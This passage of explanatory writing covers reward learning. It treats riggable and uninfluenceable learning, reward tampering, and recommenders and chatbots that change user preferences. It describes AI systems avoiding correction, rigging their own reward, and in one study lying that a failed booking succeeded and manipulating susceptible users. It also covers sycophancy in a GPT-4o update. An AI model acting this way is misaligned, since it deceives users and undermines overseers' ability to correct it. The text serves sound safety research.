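$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h),$$

where $\xi$ is its prior over possible environments. The history affects the inner sum in two ways. A policy can raise $V$ by producing histories that score well, or by producing histories that make generous reward functions more probable.

A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the average reward function that the learner expects to end up with. Whatever partial history $h_m$ it has seen so far, the sum

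$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every $\pi$. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ alone determines the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the history only provides evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed rule that links environments to rewards. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. The child's process can be any of the three kinds, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

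| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | no | no |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 50% | 50% | no | yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | yes | yes |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child cannot make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But in a world where the parents would disagree, the career still depends on which one the child asks, so the child is not learning a fact about that world. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggests a comparison with medical trials, in which an unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average and an uninfluenceable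 one is like a treatment with no effect on any patient.

The difference can matter a lot. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that is rewarded for winning and will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the player makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

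### What links the two conditions

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The two have the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policies. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments. For the chess player, this set includes environments in which the coin would land differently if the player had not made the swap.

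In the example where the parents answer independently, let $R_B$ be the banking reward and $R_D$ the medical one. The child's average starts at the midpoint, $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent moves it by $\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$, and hearing "doctor" moves it equally far the other way. The construction defines the reward in each world by adding to the midpoint the moves that both parents' answers would cause. If both would say "banker", the result is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. If they would disagree, the moves cancel and the result is the midpoint. A child who hears "banker" from the mother cannot tell these two worlds apart, and the average of their rewards is exactly $R_B$. The child therefore behaves as if it were learning a fact, but that fact is an artificial mixture of rewards that neither parent has in mind.

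The equivalence is also easily lost, because extra information tends to make an unriggable but influenceable process riggable, as Armstrong explains in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 80%. Asking her is now worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 8.2$ on average, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the child prefers to ask the mother for reasons unrelated to her judgement. If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the diary would change the chance of hearing "banker" equally for both and give the child no reason to prefer either parent.

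### Pointless questions and avoided answers

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simulated robot on a small grid. It starts one step from a pile of money and one step from a stethoscope. The father is one step away in another direction, and the mother is two steps away. The money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, the stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is, and each step subtracts 0.1. The robot adopts the first answer it hears. Until it asks a parent, its reward is an even mixture of the banking and medicine rewards.

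The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and trained a second robot to pursue whatever she would say if asked. The table compares the two robots.

| What the robot believes at the start | What the first robot does | Its reward by its own count | Its correct reward | Second robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
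| Both will say "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, answer unknown | asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the first robot knows that the mother will say "banker", it still walks over to hear it, because only an actual answer changes its reward function. Going straight to the money would give it 0.4 more reward under either reward function. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them, because an even mixture that includes banking gives more reward than medicine. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, which is a mistake whenever the parents disagree.

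A small change to the original example makes the waste more obvious. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever career is right.

| | Score under the banking reward | Score under the medical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions. But the child asks the mother, because a child who asks her adopts the banking reward and scores 9, while one who asks the father adopts the medical reward and scores 1.

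Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward. They also prove that, for any riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions leads to such a choice. The proof takes the last point at which the learner can still rig the outcome, where two actions lead to different average reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. It then replaces $R_1$ with a function that gives 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, and $R_2$ with one that gives −1 and 0. The second action gives 1 more under both functions. But the first action leads the learner to adopt $R_1$ and receive 1, while the second leads it to adopt $R_2$ and receive 0, so it takes the first. Whether a particular riggable learner makes such a choice depends on its actual reward functions.

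The certainty in these results matters, because a good learner may choose a policy that is worse *on average* under every candidate reward. Armstrong discusses this in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. Suppose one of two reward functions is right, with equal probability, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. A learner that finds out which is right and pursues it scores 1 on that function and −2 on the other. It averages −0.5 on each function, less than doing nothing would score, but it always earns 1 on the correct one.

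### Why honest probing does not bias beliefs

A dual controller also chooses its actions partly for what they will reveal, which may look like an opportunity for rigging. It isn't one if the unknown $\theta$ is a fixed fact and the controller follows Bayes' rule. For any action $u$, the average belief after the next observation $y$ is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid u)\,P(\theta \mid y, u) = \sum_y P(\theta)\,P(y \mid \theta, u) = P(\theta).$$

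This is *conservation of expected evidence*. The action affects how far the belief is likely to move, but the average belief afterward still equals the prior. In the living room, trying 20 makes the assistant certain of one ideal or the other, with equal probability. If heating makes an ideal of 22 more expensive to satisfy, the assistant would do better if the ideal were 20, but it cannot expect any action to make 20 more likely. Unlike the robot with its parents, an exact Bayesian planner also never gives up reward to avoid a free answer, because at worst it can ignore the answer.

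The protection fails if the update rule does not produce a true Bayesian posterior. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must ask two guards, one of whom lies, whether people want cake or death. It adopts the truthful guard's answer only once it is certain which guard that is. Suppose it is almost sure that the truthful guard will say "cake", but death is easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty and never commit to cake. A Bayesian in the same position would already believe that people almost certainly want cake.

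Protection also fails if future responses define the quantity being learned. Armstrong's example in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* is an AI that starts with even odds on whether its goal is cake or death and updates on whatever the programmer says. The programmer's answer creates the goal instead of revealing it, so the AI gains by getting the programmer to give the easier answer, even though the process sounds like Bayesian learning.

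More subtly, a wrong model of the person can bias what the assistant learns. Suppose the assistant believes that the occupant's yes-or-no answers are right 90% of the time, but a leading question actually gets a yes 90% of the time whatever the occupant wants. Starting from even odds, a yes raises the probability of the suggested temperature to 90%, and a no lowers it to 10%. The assistant expects the probability after an answer to average 50%, but it actually averages $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%. An assistant that plans with the same wrong model does not foresee this bias, so it has no reason to prefer leading questions. But if developers reward an assistant by trial and error for ending each conversation with a high estimated reward, it can discover that leading questions raise the estimate.

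### One system or two

Armstrong and Rohin Shah debated this kind of problem online in May 2020. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Armstrong argues that a machine with a prior over preferences still needs an assumption that connects behaviour to preferences, a need he and Mindermann had already identified. If a machine assumes that people know what they want and mostly act accordingly, it can give someone heroin, hear them ask for more, and count the request as evidence that they like it.

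Shah replied that the danger depends on the design. In one design, an estimator infers the person's reward by a fixed rule, and a separate actor with an accurate model of the world maximises the estimator's final output. That actor would give people heroin because their requests for more would lead the estimator to infer that they want it. In the other design, a single policy is optimal for an assistance game under its prior. It might give someone heroin as an experiment and draw the wrong conclusion, but it would not give them heroin in order to reach that conclusion, because conservation of expected evidence applies to it. Shah said that an actor can trick an estimator only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the actor has information the estimator lacks.

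Armstrong answered that a single system can reach the same result without any trickery. It may learn that people usually refuse heroin when asked beforehand, and usually want more once they have had it. If it must assume that people always know their own reward, it has to find a reward function that explains both facts. One such function makes heroin bad for people who were asked first and good for people who received it without being asked. The best plan according to both the estimator and the actor would then be not to ask. Armstrong added that even a legitimate reward can produce behaviour that looks like rigging. For example, an AI that is allowed to perform a beneficial operation only with the patient's consent has a reason to talk the patient into it.

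Shah then clarified that he was claiming only that an optimal policy for an assistance game does not rig its learning relative to that game's own prior, not that such a game is automatically safe. Armstrong acknowledged having misunderstood him. Shah seems right about the narrower claim, and keeping the estimator as well informed as the actor removes a real incentive to rig the learning. It does not help with the heroin example, because there the estimator and the actor share the same faulty assumption.

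Chatbot training has a separate estimator, the reward model, but in each round developers fit it before they adjust the policy, so the policy gains nothing from changing the raters' next answers.

### What each remedy gives up

A general remedy, suggested by a commenter under *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, is for the agent to plan with its current reward estimate and update the estimate only afterwards. Armstrong objected that the current estimate depends on the agent's earlier actions. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare this remedy with others in a grid where a robot should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the robot can also change its reward settings itself.

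| Design | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive | makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
| Plans by its current reward, knowing that updates will change its later behaviour | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Plans by its current reward as if no update will come | neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds |
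| Treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and learns it by Bayes' rule | visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Pursues the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy | predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

A robot has a reason to avoid learning if it plans using its current reward and foresees that the reward will be updated. An essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, gives the example of a delivery robot that thinks a package should go to the user's home with 60% probability and to the office with 40%. It maximises the more likely reward, which is 1 for home and 0 for the office. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot, there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect it to the office, for a current reward of 0. The robot would therefore give up as much as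 0.4 in reward to take a route that avoids the user. A dual controller would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user, because the meeting raises the chance of a correct delivery from 60% to 100%.

If the robot ignores future reward updates when it plans, it no longer avoids the user, but it has no reason to seek the user out either. This is certainty equivalence applied to the reward. In the grid, the robot gets the correction because the user is standing in its way. If the user stood elsewhere, the robot would probably go on collecting rocks. Still, people can correct the robot at any time without anticipating why they might need to.

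A robot that learns the intended reward directly, as in an assistance game, again has a reason to ask. Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive can be too strong, and that a robot might forcefully interrogate its user. The robot also ignores any correction it considers uninformative, so if its model of the person is wrong, it can dismiss a valid correction, as the overconfident robot with the off switch did. The robot cannot learn that model from its data, so the designers have to supply it.

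The counterfactual design needs no such model. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent told to maximise the reward function written on a note in an envelope. If someone wrote the note an hour ago, the instruction is uninfluenceable. If someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what someone *would have written* had the agent stayed switched off, the agent gains nothing by forging the note, because a forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written. The agent may seek evidence about that, but it can ignore a real correction that the person would not have given under the default policy. Suppose a cleaning robot scratches the floor and its owner tells it to stop. The owner would never have thought of that instruction if the robot had stayed switched off, so the robot may disregard it.

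An uninfluenceable learning process can still lead to a bad goal. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, Armstrong notes that a process is uninfluenceable if it never learns anything, or if it finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent that always pursues human smiles. It cannot change its reward function, but it has a strong incentive to drug people into smiling.

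Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of the designs. The robot learns about the intended reward and plans ahead for what it may find out, but it ignores the possibility that people might replace the learning process. It then has no reason to prevent the replacement, and if the learning goes wrong, its users can switch it to following their latest instructions. The essay on Arbital proposes that the robot also learn what people think of its methods, since most users would object to a robot that avoids them to escape correction.

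Even with these repairs, preventing rigging conflicts with letting people correct the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so strictly ruling out rigging would require designers to settle a great deal in advance. Designers are likely to get some of this wrong, so it seems sensible to accept a little rigging in exchange for the ability to make corrections, and Armstrong is open to this. How much rigging is tolerable depends on how well the learner can predict and manipulate the people who correct it.

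### When the person changes

The designs that protect the learning process need a fixed target, either a fact about the person or what would have happened under a default policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an assistant that can change what the person wants. In one example, it can make Bob a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, rates each later one at +100. An assistant that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Conservation of expected evidence does not prevent this, because Bob's future preference is a part of the state that the assistant can change, as in Kanwal and Tran's model, rather than a hidden fact.

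Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the assistant's reason to convert him. But if he already believed the theories at the start, the same rule would make the assistant keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

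Forbidding all influence would rule out ordinary help. In his reply to Shah, Armstrong imagines a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an assistant argue for trying strawberries but not force heroin on anyone, though in both cases the person ends up wanting more. Carroll and colleagues find that changing the story behind an example while keeping its numbers the same can make the influence seem harmful or desirable, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable.

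## Recommenders and chatbots that change the tastes they measure

An assistant that turns Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories changes the preferences it is supposed to learn. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, may do the same on a large scale, but it is hard to tell whether they do from ordinary records of what people watch.

Take an example made for this text. A video service measures a user's taste for boxing videos in points. Each week the taste changes by

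$$d + \kappa u,$$

where $u$ is the share of boxing in the user's feed, $d$ is the change that would happen anyway, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the feed's influence. The service has always kept the share at 0.5, and the taste has risen by 0.1 points a week. Perhaps the user was becoming a boxing fan anyway, with $d = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0$. Perhaps the feed did it, with $d = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.2$. The user may even be losing interest while the feed more than makes up for it, with $d = -0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.4$. The records fit all three explanations equally well, however many weeks they cover, so this is an invisible direction like the self-tuning regulator's.

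| Share of boxing in the feed | Weekly change if the taste moves by itself | Weekly change if the feed moves it | Weekly change if the feed props it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The service should act differently depending on which explanation is right. If the user's interest in boxing is growing on its own, showing more boxing keeps up with it, but if the feed is causing the growth, showing more boxing creates the demand that seems to justify it.

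A service that adjusts the share to the taste will not quickly find out whether the feed is moving the taste. Suppose the taste starts at 5 points and the share is always a tenth of the taste. After five weeks, the taste is 5.50 points if it moves by itself and 5.52 if the feed moves it. After 35 weeks, it is 8.5 or 10. By then the acceleration in the second case is obvious, but the service could attribute it to a boom in boxing.

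Varying the share at random separates the explanations. Suppose the service randomly assigns some users a share of 0.25 for a week and others a share of 0.75, so that existing fans don't all end up in the same group. If $\kappa$ is zero, both groups change equally on average. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, they end up 0.1 points apart on average. When individual weekly changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, separating these two values of $\kappa$ by two standard errors takes 800 users per group. With shares of 0.45 and 0.55, it takes 20,000 per group.

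A single user would have to alternate between 0.25 and 0.75 for about 31 years to provide the same evidence, so in practice the service can learn only averages, which can hide a susceptible minority. If $\kappa$ is 0.2 for 2% of users and zero for the rest, the gap between the 0.25 and 0.75 groups shrinks to 0.002 points. Detecting it takes two million users per group, unless the service already knows which users to look at.

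### A recommender that plans ahead

A recommender may have an incentive to change users' tastes even if nobody intends it to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Their tastes start near 130 degrees, but users are easier to satisfy near 80 or 270 degrees because they choose more predictably there. One recommender maximises immediate engagement, and another plans for the long term. A third also plans ahead, but its objective includes how well its recommendations suit both the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

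| Recommender | Engagement by tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term with all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but what users ended up watching had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The third recommender avoided this but had 30% less engagement than the second, and its high total is unsurprising because it was trained on that sum. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, so the simulation shows that an incentive to change tastes can exist but doesn't measure how strong it is on a real platform.

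A real platform cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but scored the manipulative ones too highly, giving one long-term recommender a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers expect such a model to work for new recommenders only if its data come from many different ones, just as the boxing example required variation. Their baseline is also imperfect, because a random feed still influences people. If a tenth of the feed is boxing, it reveals $d + 0.1\kappa$, not $d$.

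People can also refuse what a recommender offers. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who decide whether to consume an item according to their changing opinions, and studies which policies would limit how far those opinions drift. Its suggestions for future research include policies that adjust recommendations as opinions shift.

### Experiments with real users

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran one of the few long experiments on whether a feed changes what people think. In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative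 direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed detectably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. In the boxing example, users who kept the same feed would continue to drift, so switching it off would soon make a difference. The result on X suggests that the algorithm's influence either levels off or persists after it is switched off, and there is some evidence that it persists. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Those feeds contained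 about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although the sample was small and the margin of error was wide.

An experiment that only removes an influence can therefore miss its effect. This may be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 US election, found no effect on political attitudes. But people on X had chosen their original feeds, so those who started without the algorithm may have been easier to sway. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but there could still be unrecorded ones.

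Short experiments have found that recommendations change political attitudes very little. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose more videos from recommendations. For some participants, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others saw an equal mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not, and also found little effect.

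The results on X and on the imitation YouTube could both be right. If an effect of 0.12 standard deviations built up evenly over 49 daily sessions, one session would contribute about 0.0025, and detecting that would take more than a million people per group. This calculation may overstate the case for slow accumulation, since the first video had some effect on moderates within a single session. Liu and colleagues say their study cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on small susceptible groups. The study does count against the popular claim that a few clicks on YouTube's recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists.

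### When the recommender learns too

In the boxing example only the taste changes, but a real recommender also updates its estimate of the taste. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report an example from one of China's largest short-video platforms in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a random tenth of its users a higher chance of seeing a video of a celebrity urging them to go to bed. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one of these videos. About 18% of the treated group received one, compared with 2% of the control group.

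The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, its night-time use was still 3.6% higher. For people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, the estimated rise in night-time use was 93%. That is a large effect to attribute to one video of less than 30 seconds.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally probed the users' tastes. The recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it, so it was stuck, like a seller who never tries a better price. The reminders produced new evidence, and the recommender then changed the feed. The share of games rose by about 4% and the share of books fell by about 2%, and both changes lasted after the campaign.

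The reminders may also have changed what people liked. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at which videos the platform recommended and how often people watched them. Recommendations increased most in categories that celebrity fans already tended to see. Users became more likely to watch recommended videos in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which a different system handles, did not change. These results fit a recommender that got better at matching videos to people, but the researchers acknowledge that the campaign may also have made people more attached to the app. Freezing the recommender's estimates for half of the treated users would have been a more direct test. If the extra viewing had persisted in that half, it would have had to come from a change in the users themselves.

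The tests that platforms run before launching a new recommender can also give a misleading idea of what would happen if everyone switched to it. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that such a test usually gives the new system to a small group while everyone else keeps the old one. The old system therefore continues to shape which videos are popular, what creators make and what data the new one learns from.

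### Experimenting on someone's taste

A test of how a feed changes people may leave them changed, whereas a room cools down again after an engineer tests its heater by turning it up. In the boxing example, if $\kappa$ is 0.2, a user who spends one week at a share of 0.75 ends up 0.05 points keener on boxing than they would at the usual share. In the model, a week at 0.25 would undo this, but the asymmetry on X is a reason not to rely on that.

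Making the variation smaller can increase the experiment's total effect on people. The version with shares of 0.25 and 0.75 moves 1,600 people by 0.05 points each, or 80 points in total. The version with 0.45 and 0.55 moves 40,000 people by 0.01 points each, or 400 points in total. The smaller variation is preferable if tiny changes do people no harm, but it involves many more people, so asking them all is harder.

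If the feed causes the drift, a service that refuses to experiment is still changing every user's taste each week without knowing it. Platforms also vary their feeds all the time for commercial reasons. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or series in a particular language, and less of everything else. The experiment was meant to check a model of how recommendations affect what people choose, and the changes were no larger than those in the company's routine tests.

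For content that may be harmful, it seems better to test by showing less of it. Comparing shares of 0 and 0.5 gives as much information as comparing 0.25 and 0.75, and nobody sees more boxing than before, though some users miss videos they would have enjoyed. Such a test would also have missed the effect on X, which appeared only when people switched the algorithm on. The alternative there was to ask for consent, as Gauthier and colleagues did. An ethics committee approved their study, and the participants knew which feed they were using. But people who agree to take part may be less susceptible than those who refuse.

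An experiment of this kind is hard to justify unless someone will act on the answer. How a platform uses the answer also matters, because a company can use the same estimate to leave tastes alone or to push them towards whatever is most profitable. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use campaigns like the sleep reminders to discover hidden preferences, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the reminders' aim of getting people to sleep.

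### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. If developers instead train on users' thumbs-up ratings, the rater is the person the chatbot has been talking to, so it can learn to treat different people differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a language model with eight billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model almost always behaved well. When users asked for help with a booking and the tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when it reported the error. When users wanted to hear that it was all right to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them. When they were unsure whether to try something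 harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so in this case the model got higher ratings by changing the user's situation.

At first all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users susceptible and gave the model background information that hinted at which ones. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

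A simplified calculation shows why so few susceptible users are enough. Suppose they approve only of harmful answers and everyone else approves only of helpful ones. A chatbot that always gives helpful answers pleases 98% of users, and one that always gives harmful answers pleases 2%. One that can tell the groups apart and give each the answers it approves of pleases 100%. The size of the minority affects how soon the chatbot learns this strategy in training, but the strategy wins more approval however small the minority is. It is also easy to overlook, because someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

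Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the model scored the same after training as before. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination.

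All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues consider the ratings realistic only for a minority of real people. The result is still a serious warning, because a minority is enough for a chatbot to learn such behaviour. It is less informative about how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn it, since real ratings are rarer and less consistent than simulated ones.

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings from users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that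 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not have shown whether the chatbot was better or just more flattering, since either change would raise its ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A forum post that quotes the statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), includes the company's admission that it had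 focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI does not say how much of the flattery came from the ratings, and it gives no evidence that the update changed what users wanted. Most users probably liked praise already. The incident therefore supports the claim that approval is a poor measure of what is good for people more than the claim that chatbots change their tastes. Users may come to expect constant agreement after getting used to it, but testing that would take a comparison over months, and the faulty version was available for only a few days.

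### Which preferences should count

Suppose all these measurements succeed, so that a designer knows exactly what a person wants now and how every possible feed would change it. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that includes Bob's conversion, start from this assumption and find that the designer still does not know what to do. Most of the objectives they compare add up rewards over time,

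$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the system's action and $\theta$ is the set of preferences used to judge the result. They disagree about which $\theta$ to use.

| Preferences that count | Reason for choosing them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The person living through an experience should judge it | Rewards a system for making people easier to please |
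| Those the person has at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Those the person has at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing them | Locks in old wishes, and may still change the person |
| Those the person would have had without the system | People can develop naturally | Gives no credit for helping people to develop further |
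| Current ones, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Rules out influence | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | The system cannot plan to benefit from later changes | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designers consider right | Some preferences deserve more weight than others | Someone has to choose, and pursuing them may change them |
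| Every set the person could come to have | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the system | May also permit nothing except inaction |

Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences can fail, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry. He then hates the life, which is worth −10 per step under his new preferences, but the assistant keeps him at it because his old self would have approved. Updating the preferences from time to time doesn't always solve the problem. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, for example, he will say that he wants to see more of them.

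A longer planning horizon can help or harm users. A short horizon protects Bob, because converting him benefits the system only later. But a system that plans further ahead avoids misleading headlines, which get a click today and lose the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The last rule in the table compares a policy $\pi$ with doing nothing, and requires

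$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could have},$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward judged by $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other passing policy improves on for some versions of the person without making it worse for others. This allows a tutor to change a pupil if the pupil would approve both before and after. It gives Bob's assistant nothing to do, because the original Bob objects to any exposure. For a recommender it is also unclear what doing nothing means, since even a chronological feed shows people something.

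The boxing example shows why better identification cannot settle the choice between these rules. Suppose experiments have established that $d$ is 0 and $\kappa$ is 0.2. Starting from 5 points, ten weeks without boxing leave the taste at 5, and ten weeks of only boxing raise it to 7. The service can now predict that the user with 7 points would be glad of the boxing, and that the user with 5 might have preferred something else. More data would make both predictions more precise, but would not settle which user to please. In the earlier sections, the true parameters were enough to determine the best policy, but here someone must also decide whose judgement counts.

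Identification still helps, because it shows how much depends on that decision. If $\kappa$ is zero, the service is not responsible for the change, and no feed can prevent it. But the service may still have to decide which wishes to follow. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between the two instructions even if it did not cause her to change her mind.

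Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count. They also suggest letting people express preferences about how their wishes change. Someone might welcome a feed that gradually teaches them to enjoy opera but object to one that does the same for gambling. Viewing records don't contain this information, so a designer would have to ask for it, preferably before the feed can influence the answer.
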